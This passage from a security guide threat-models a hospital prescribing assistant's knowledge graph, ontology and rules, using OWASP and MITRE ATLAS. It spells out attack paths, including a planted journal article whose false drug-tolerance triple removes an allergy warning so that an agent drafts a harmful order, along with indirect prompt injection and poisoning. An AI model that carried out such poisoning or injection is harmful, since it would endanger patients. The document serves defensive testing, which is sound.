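4. Apply the ATLAS techniques and OWASP entries at each boundary, and use the test for new entries where none fits.
5. Trace how far a change to each asset would spread by inference.
6. Choose controls, and name the person responsible for each.
7. Test the controls, and test again whenever the system changes.

Most of this work is the same for any software. A symbolic layer adds the most work to two steps, listing who or what can write to it and tracing its inferences.

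### Who can change each part

A database's permission settings show which accounts can write to it, but not who supplied the content those accounts store. A journal author without an account at the hospital can still add facts about drugs through the extractor, so the list needs a column for people who can write to the database indirectly.

| Asset | Who writes directly | Whose work reaches it indirectly |
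|---|---|---|
| Facts about patients | Extractor, records staff | Patients, other clinics |
| Facts about drugs | Extractor | Authors of journal articles |
| Identity links | Extractor, records staff | Anyone who writes a source document |
| Ontology | Nightly import, the hospital's own editors | The supplier's staff, and the editors of any vocabulary it imports |
| Rules | Pharmacists | Authors of shared rule packages |
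| Stored conclusions | Reasoner | Everyone in the rows above |

A trust boundary belongs wherever the hospital trusts the indirect writers less than the direct ones. The last row is easy to miss because only the reasoner has permission to store conclusions, but anyone who can change a premise can change what the reasoner stores.

### How far a change spreads

To measure how far the effects of a deletion spread, the team removes one axiom from a copy of the system, runs the reasoner on a set of test orders and counts the lost warnings. Repeating this for 10,000 axioms, at one minute per run, would take a single computer about a week.

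The reasoner's traces reduce the number of deletions the team has to test. In a monotonic system, deleting an axiom can remove a warning only if the axiom appears in that warning's derivation, so the team can skip every axiom that appears in none of the traces. It still has to rerun the reasoner without each of the others, because a second derivation may still produce the warning.

Added triples need a separate check. For each relation that follows "unless" or "no" in a rule, the team adds a test triple and counts the warnings that disappear. Review matters most for the relations with the highest counts.

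### All ten OWASP entries for the hospital

Security teams use the OWASP list as a coverage checklist, as Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* notes. The table applies all ten entries of the 2026 edition to the hospital's symbolic layer. The mapping is a synthesis, and the proposed entries come from earlier sections.

The evidence column grades attacks on symbolic layers using the maturity definitions of MITRE ATLAS, but the grades are not MITRE's own. "Untested" means there appears to be no published test.

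| OWASP entry | Symbolic asset | ATLAS technique | Treatment | Evidence | Main control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM01 Prompt Injection | Names and descriptions in the graph | Indirect prompt injection (AML.T0051.001) | As it stands; proposed entry for stored instructions (*Extracted Graph Text*) | Demonstrated for queries; untested for stored instructions | Typed fields that keep free text away from the ordering agent |
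| LLM02 Sensitive Information Disclosure | Facts about patients | RAG Databases (AML.T0085.000) | As it stands; ordinary security for inferred secrets | Feasible | The user's access rights, applied before retrieval |
| LLM03 Excessive Agency | Facts that grant permission | AI Agent Context Poisoning (AML.T0080) | Proposed entry (*Permission Fact Injection*) | Untested as a whole | Only approvers can write such facts |
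| LLM04 Supply Chain | Ontology releases, rule packages | AI Supply Chain Compromise: Data (AML.T0010.002) | Proposed entries (*Ontology Tampering*, *Rule Tampering*) | Untested | Comparison of conclusions before and after each release |
| LLM05 Data and Model Poisoning | Triples, identity links | RAG Poisoning (AML.T0070) | Reinterpreted; proposed entry for identity links | Feasible | Approval of documents before extraction |
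| LLM06 Unbounded Consumption | Queries, reasoner | Resource-Intensive Queries (AML.T0034.001) | As it stands | Feasible on ordinary databases | Time and depth limits that return an error |
| LLM07 Misinformation | Derivations shown to staff | Citations (AML.T0067.000) | Reinterpreted | Untested | Source and date beside every premise |
| LLM08 Hidden Context Exposure | Schema, ontology, rules | Discover AI Model Ontology (AML.T0013) | Reinterpreted | Untested for rules | Rules that stay safe when outsiders know them |
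| LLM09 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | Search index for entities | Retrieval Content Crafting (AML.T0066) | As it stands | Feasible | Exact lookups for safety-critical facts |
| LLM10 Improper Output Handling | Queries that a model writes | AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0053) | As it stands | Demonstrated | Read-only account, query templates |

The two "Demonstrated" grades are generous. They rest mainly on Keysight's attack on LangChain, which used real software but a database of only three records. A strict reader could call that a laboratory result and grade both as Feasible.

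The table covers the prescribing assistant. If the hospital also installed the ward camera, the table would need another row with no OWASP entry. That row would list Evade AI Model (AML.T0015) as the technique and the proposed mitigation *Test Intermediate Symbols* as the control.

### From a journal article to a drafted order

A threat table lists attacks one at a time, so the team should also trace a few complete attack paths through the system. Suppose the allergy rule has an exception for drugs that allergic patients are known to tolerate, and the extractor can record such findings from journal articles. An attacker could then use a false finding to remove a warning without changing any patient's record.

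| Step | What happens | Entry | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An attacker publishes an article with an invented trial, in which patients with a penicillin allergy tolerated amoxicillin | Retrieval Content Crafting (AML.T0066) | Assumed |
| 2 | The extractor writes (amoxicillin, tolerated in, penicillin allergy) | RAG Poisoning (AML.T0070), reinterpreted | 0.3 |
| 3 | The exception applies, and the warning for patient 17 disappears | None; closest to the proposed *Permission Fact Injection* | 0.5 |
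| 4 | The ordering agent drafts an order for amoxicillin | AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0053) | 0.8 |

These probabilities are illustrative. Once the article is in print, the path succeeds with probability 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.12. If a pharmacist must approve any triple that would switch off a warning, and this cuts the probability of the third step from 0.5 to 0.05, the path's probability falls to 0.3 × 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.012.

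The missing entry at the third step matters because the review has its effect there. *Permission Fact Injection* would cover the step if its definition included facts that cancel a warning as well as facts that grant permission. The hospital could also forbid the extractor to write "tolerated in". That would close this path completely, but staff would then have to enter genuine findings by hand.

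Multiplying the chances is correct only if each one already takes the earlier steps into account. A team that measures each step separately and multiplies the averages can get the wrong answer, because one cause may affect several steps. Suppose that half of all planted articles are convincing and half are crude:

| Type of article | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Whole path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 40.5% |
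| Crude | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.7% |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20.6% |

The average chance at each step is the same as before, but the path now succeeds 20.6% of the time instead of 12%. An attacker who can write convincingly would always do so, and would succeed about 40% of the time. The pharmacist's review may have the same problem, since an article that fools the extractor may also fool a tired reviewer.

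Attackers can also try more than once. If each article independently has a 1.2% chance of working, the chance that at least one of ten works is 1 − 0.988¹⁰, or 11%, which nearly cancels the benefit of the review.

Severity needs its own column, because a probability does not measure harm. A forged letter with a 12% chance of removing one patient's warning is ten times as likely to work as the journal article after review, which has a 1.2% chance. But the article's false triple about amoxicillin removes that warning for all 500 patients with a penicillin allergy, so the article exposes an average of 6 patients per attempt and the letter 0.12.

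Even that average can't show differences that would matter to a hospital, such as whether a patient has a fatal reaction or gets a less suitable drug. The team should record the worst likely harm, the number of patients exposed and how long the error could go unnoticed. It should not combine these into one number, because a high chance of minor harm could then outrank a small chance of several deaths.

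### Testing the path

The hospital can test the path on a copy of the system that contains no real patient data. Testers plant articles like those an attacker might write, then record whether the triple appears, whether the warning disappears and whether the agent drafts the order. These records show which control failed. Testing the whole path also avoids the mistake of multiplying the average success rates of its steps.

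Language models and people may respond differently to the same attack each time, so one successful defence proves little. If an attack fails in all of *n* independent trials, the team can be 95% confident that its true success rate is below about 3/*n*. The team therefore needs about 60 trials with no approvals to show that pharmacists approve fewer than 5% of harmful triples, and about 250 trials with no successes to show that the whole path succeeds less than 1.2% of the time.

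These limits apply only to attacks like the ones tested. *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (2026), which measured how well defences cover the OWASP entries, says its results hold for the tested probes and do not guarantee protection in general. Teams should also test without the control to measure its effect. *STRIDE-AI* (2026) did this with a small Llama model, and attacks succeeded 80% of the time before mitigation and 15% afterwards. That test used a single sandbox, but it shows that attacks can still succeed after a control is added, which is why "we added a control" is a poor entry in a threat model.

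Ready-made tests leave large gaps. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026) built a taxonomy of 507 attack types from 932 papers and checked six public benchmarks against it. None tested any of the 27 types that disrupt a service. A hospital that relied only on these benchmarks would never test whether a heavy query or a planted contradiction could stop its warnings.

MITRE is also developing playbooks for rehearsing attacks on AI systems. Cunningham and Dotter say that the playbooks come with code that lets testers choose the model, and that MITRE plans to release the initial code publicly. The first scenarios included prompt injection against company chatbots. The hospital would have to write its own tests for a moved class or a false identity link.

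### STRIDE and MAESTRO

ATLAS and OWASP supply lists of threats. Other methods tell a team where to look for them. The best known is STRIDE, which Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg created in 1999, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The team takes each part of the diagram and asks which of six things could go wrong. All six have examples in the hospital's symbolic layer:

- Spoofing: an agent records an approval under a pharmacist's name.
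- Tampering: a supplier's release omits an axiom.
- Repudiation: nobody can establish who added an exception to a rule.
- Information disclosure: a clerk infers a diagnosis from a prescription.
- Denial of service: a planted contradiction halts the reasoner.
- Elevation of privilege: an agent writes a fact that a rule treats as permission.

STRIDE therefore needs no new threat categories for this purpose, but it examines one part or data flow at a time. The team would find the tampering at the ontology, while the harm appears several steps later in the ordering system. They can connect the two by tracing the inferences between them.

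MAESTRO, from the Cloud Security Alliance, divides an AI agent system into seven layers: foundation models, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment infrastructure, evaluation and observability, security and compliance, and the wider agent ecosystem. *Securing Agentic AI* (2025) prefers MAESTRO to the OWASP list and the general methods STRIDE and PASTA, arguing that these cannot be used to trace a threat through an agent's memory, planning and tool use.

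In MAESTRO, the hospital's graph and ontology fit under data operations. Its rules could go under agent frameworks or under security and compliance, and its reasoner has no obvious place. A team that uses MAESTRO should therefore add the reasoner to the diagram. Otherwise, the team may never discuss the component that turns a false fact into a missing warning.

The two methods work well together because MAESTRO helps a team notice parts missing from the diagram, and STRIDE supplies questions about each part. Infosecurity Magazine recommends MAESTRO for describing what the team is building and ATLAS or OWASP for identifying what can go wrong. It suggests AIDEFEND, a collection of mitigations, for defences and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework for checking the work. Some researchers extend STRIDE instead. *ASTRIDE* (2025) adds a category for attacks specific to AI agents and automates the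 analysis by having several AI models interpret the diagram and another reconcile their answers.

### Scoring threats with AIVSS

The AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), from OWASP, scores how severe a flaw is when an AI agent is involved. It starts from CVSS, the standard severity score for software flaws, which runs from 0 to 10. It then adds an amount for the agent's powers. Version 0.8 uses this formula:

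AIVSS = (B + (10 − B) × F/10 × T) × M

- B is the CVSS base score.
- F is the sum of ten factors, such as autonomy, access to tools and lasting memory. Each scores 0, 0.5 or 1.
- T reflects how far attackers have got: 1 for real attacks, 0.97 for a working demonstration and 0.5 for a theoretical flaw.
- M reflects the defences: 1 for weak ones, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones.

In one OWASP example, which resembles the attacks on graphs, an employee poisons the database that a public relations agent retrieves from, and the agent leaks company information. The CVSS score is 5.8 (medium) and the factors add up to 7.5, so the final score is 5.8 + 4.2 × 0.75 × 0.97 = 8.9 (high).

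Scoring the factors takes some judgment. OWASP gives this agent the maximum score for self-modification because the agent retrieves poisoned text, although its rubric limits that score to agents that can alter their tools, control flow or code. Scoring that factor as 0 would lower the result to 8.4, which is still high. OWASP advises teams to compare severity bands rather than decimals, and not to average scores.

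The version matters more. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a protocol for payments by AI agents, used version 0.5, which averages the CVSS score with the sum of the factors. That formula would give the poisoned database 6.5, a medium score.

Averaging is particularly misleading for a symbolic layer, because a reasoner is predictable and traceable and so scores low on most factors. For example, a deleted axiom with a CVSS score of 8.0 and a factor sum of 2 would score 4.9 under version 0.5 and 8.4 under version 0.8. The older formula would lower the score because the reasoner is predictable, even though that predictability makes the error affect every patient in the same way.

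Version 0.8, by contrast, can score serious flaws too low. Strong defences reduce even a score of 10 to 6.7, so every well-defended flaw is rated medium at worst. OWASP calls that limit provisional. Neither version's score reflects how many patients a flaw affects. The hospital can use AIVSS to compare its assistant with other software, but still needs the separate record of harm.

A score also depends on the setting. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) used CVSS to score an attack that wastes a model's computing time in two scenarios. The score was higher when the attacker needed no privileges than when the attacker needed high ones. The hospital should therefore score each flaw in its own system rather than copy a number from a catalogue.

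### How completely and consistently do these methods work?

Studies suggest that any one method misses a substantial share of threats. *Beyond the Mandate* used MAESTRO to catalogue 48 threats to the payments protocol, then ran STRIDE-GPT, which uses a language model to apply STRIDE, on five versions of the system. The tool's 124 suggestions covered 32 of the 48 threats, 19 fully and 13 in part, and added none that the catalogue lacked. Two outside reviewers judged all 16 missed threats valid and distinct, after settling one disagreement.

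This does not show that MAESTRO is better than STRIDE, because the researchers built the catalogue carefully over the whole project, whereas the tool ran once per version. A human team using STRIDE might have found more.

Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, applied three threat-modelling methods designed for AI to a company's working system, which reads customers' emails and writes market reports. They compared the results with the 2025 OWASP list, in which nine of the ten entries were relevant. They found threats under three entries with one method and under four with each of the other two. With none of the methods did they find threats under Supply Chain, Improper Output Handling, Excessive Agency, System Prompt Leakage or Misinformation.

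That gap is serious for a symbolic layer because changed ontologies and false permissions, which account for three of the proposed entries, come under Supply Chain and Excessive Agency. A hospital that used only one of these methods might never discuss those threats. The study covered a single system, and the researchers decided how the threats matched the OWASP entries, so the exact counts may not hold elsewhere.

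Older experiments with people found similar limits. In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen observed 57 master's students using STRIDE. The method took a relatively long time and analysts often overlooked threats, according to a summary by Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues.

The choice between versions of STRIDE seems to matter less. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2022) compared examining a diagram part by part with examining the interactions between parts. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024) reports that the teams that examined interactions did better, but not by a statistically significant margin.

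Long lists can also mislead. In *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019), a team in the car industry documented 27 threats with STRIDE, and another team documented 13 with a variant that narrows the analysis. Fifteen of the 27 lacked a clear attack scenario or vulnerability, which left 12 usable threats, while all 13 on the shorter list were usable. An entry such as "someone could tamper with the ontology" would have the same fault, because it leaves out who could change which axiom and which warnings would disappear.

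Less research has tested whether different people rate threats consistently. For *Beyond the Mandate*, eight specialists rated a sample of 25 threats with the older AIVSS formula, and 111 of their 120 ratings (92.5%) fell in the same severity band as the original rating. Corrected for chance, agreement was 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement, but with a wide margin of error (0.52 to 0.98). The raters also had two practice examples and a detailed rubric. *STRIDE-AI* relies on analysts' judgment for its scores, and whether different analysts would give similar scores is still untested.

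No such study appears to exist for knowledge graphs, ontologies or rules. Until one does, the hospital could have two teams work separately and then compare their tables. If each team finds many threats that the other missed, there are probably more that neither found.

### Machine-readable threat models

A threat model in a spreadsheet becomes outdated whenever someone edits a rule or MITRE publishes a release. A program can keep it current if the descriptions of the system and the threats are both machine-readable. MITRE's *ATLAS Data* repository provides the whole catalogue in one file, ATLAS.yaml, and a schema for it. The hospital could compare each monthly release with the previous one and flag every row of its table whose technique has changed.

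The ATLAS Knowledge Graph also lets people query the links between entries. It would suit questions that follow several links, such as which mitigations apply to the techniques in a given case study.

In 2024, researchers turned ATT&CK and ATLAS into an ontology that a standard reasoner can use. ATLAS did not record which defences later attacks had broken, so the researchers added attacks and defences from about 60 papers and linked them. An analyst can now query the ontology for defences against altered images that have since failed. Confirming that a defence still works is harder, because the reasoner treats a missing fact as unknown, so the lack of a recorded failure does not show that none occurred. The ontology uses a release of ATLAS with only 46 techniques, so a team would need to rebuild it before relying on it.

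*A domain-specific knowledge graph for reasoning over AI security threats and defenses* (July 2026) built a much larger graph by extracting attacks and defences from 780 papers. The pipeline accepted a triple only if it could attach a supporting quotation from the paper. When papers disagreed about whether a defence stops an attack, the graph kept both claims.

On a test set of 600 expert-checked triples, 92% of the extracted triples were correct. The reported F1 score of 0.84 implies that the extractor found about 77% of the triples it should have. For 73% of the attacks, the graph contained at least one defence with support and no contradiction. When the researchers used the graph to recommend defences for attacks they had held back, its first suggestion was right 39% of the time. That is good enough to give an analyst ideas, but not to choose controls automatically. A quotation also shows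 only that a paper made a claim, which may be false. The graph covers attacks on models, so it is unlikely to help much with a deleted axiom.

All these resources describe threats in general. In *Towards Securing AI Integrated Business Processes*, Engelberg, Shaked and colleagues propose joining this general knowledge to a model of one organisation's work. In their example, an AI agent helps to select job applicants. The model links prompt injection to the agent's language model, and the language model to the correctness of the selection. A reasoner could then infer that an applicant's CV might corrupt the result, and suggest that a person check it. The work is preliminary, and the automated reasoning does not exist yet.

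The hospital could apply the same idea to its own diagram with a rule such as this:

*If model m reads text from outside the hospital, and m can write relation r, and a safety rule has an exception that depends on r, then report a threat.*

When m is the extractor and r is "tolerated in", the rule finds the path from the journal article to the missing warning. It would also report a new threat as soon as a pharmacist added another exception of this kind, rather than at the next annual review. The threat model would then itself be a symbolic layer and need the same protection, because someone could hide a real attack path by deleting one data flow from it.

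### Gaps in D3FEND

D3FEND, MITRE's catalogue of defences, links them to attacks through the digital artifacts that both involve, such as files, accounts and network traffic. If an attack changes a type of file and a defence checks that type of file, a program can infer that the defence may help.

In August 2026, MITRE's *RAG Poisoning* page in D3FEND defined the technique, stated that it had no artifacts yet and invited contributions. With no artifacts from which to infer defences, an automated tool would return an empty list for the technique that most attacks on the hospital's graph resemble. A team could misread the empty list as a sign that nothing can be done.

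MITRE may have added artifacts since, so a team should check the page before relying on the link. In the meantime, the team can enter its controls by hand. Useful artifacts to propose would include the stored triple, the provenance record, the ontology file and the rule file. The last two would help with supply-chain attacks as well as poisoning.

### Submitting an entry to ATLAS

Outsiders can propose techniques, mitigations and case studies to ATLAS through the new submission process that Cunningham and Dotter describe. A proposal should show why the existing entries are not enough. It needs a definition, a suggested place in the matrix, the closest existing entry, the defence missing from that entry, and evidence. The case for *Ontology Tampering* has everything except the evidence, which would be a published experiment that others can repeat from its description. The proposal should leave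 the identifier for MITRE to assign.

The right catalogue for a technique depends on the evidence for it. MITRE does not add a technique to ATT&CK if it is hypothetical or has worked only in a laboratory or red-team exercise. ATLAS accepts laboratory and red-team results, at its Feasible and Demonstrated levels. A proposal about ontologies should therefore go to ATLAS until someone finds a real attacker using the method.

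The hospital's test of the journal path could provide stronger evidence than most academic experiments. If the copy of the system used the real extractor, ontology and rules, a successful attack would be a red-team exercise on a realistic system. The hospital could write it up as a case study, listing the technique used at each step, and submit it with the proposed entry. Before submitting it, the hospital should fix the weakness and leave out details that would help someone attack other hospitals with the same supplier.

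Some proposals are more ready than others. The sub-technique for identity links is the best supported, because Wen and colleagues showed that small edits can split one entity into several. Their result supports a Feasible rating for broken links but not for false ones, which still need a test. *Ontology Tampering*, *Rule Tampering*, *Permission Fact Injection* and *Extracted Graph Text* all need a first experiment. *Test Intermediate Symbols* is a mitigation, so it needs evidence that the check finds hidden backdoors. The DeepProbLog study provides some, because its researchers could see the backdoors inside the network.
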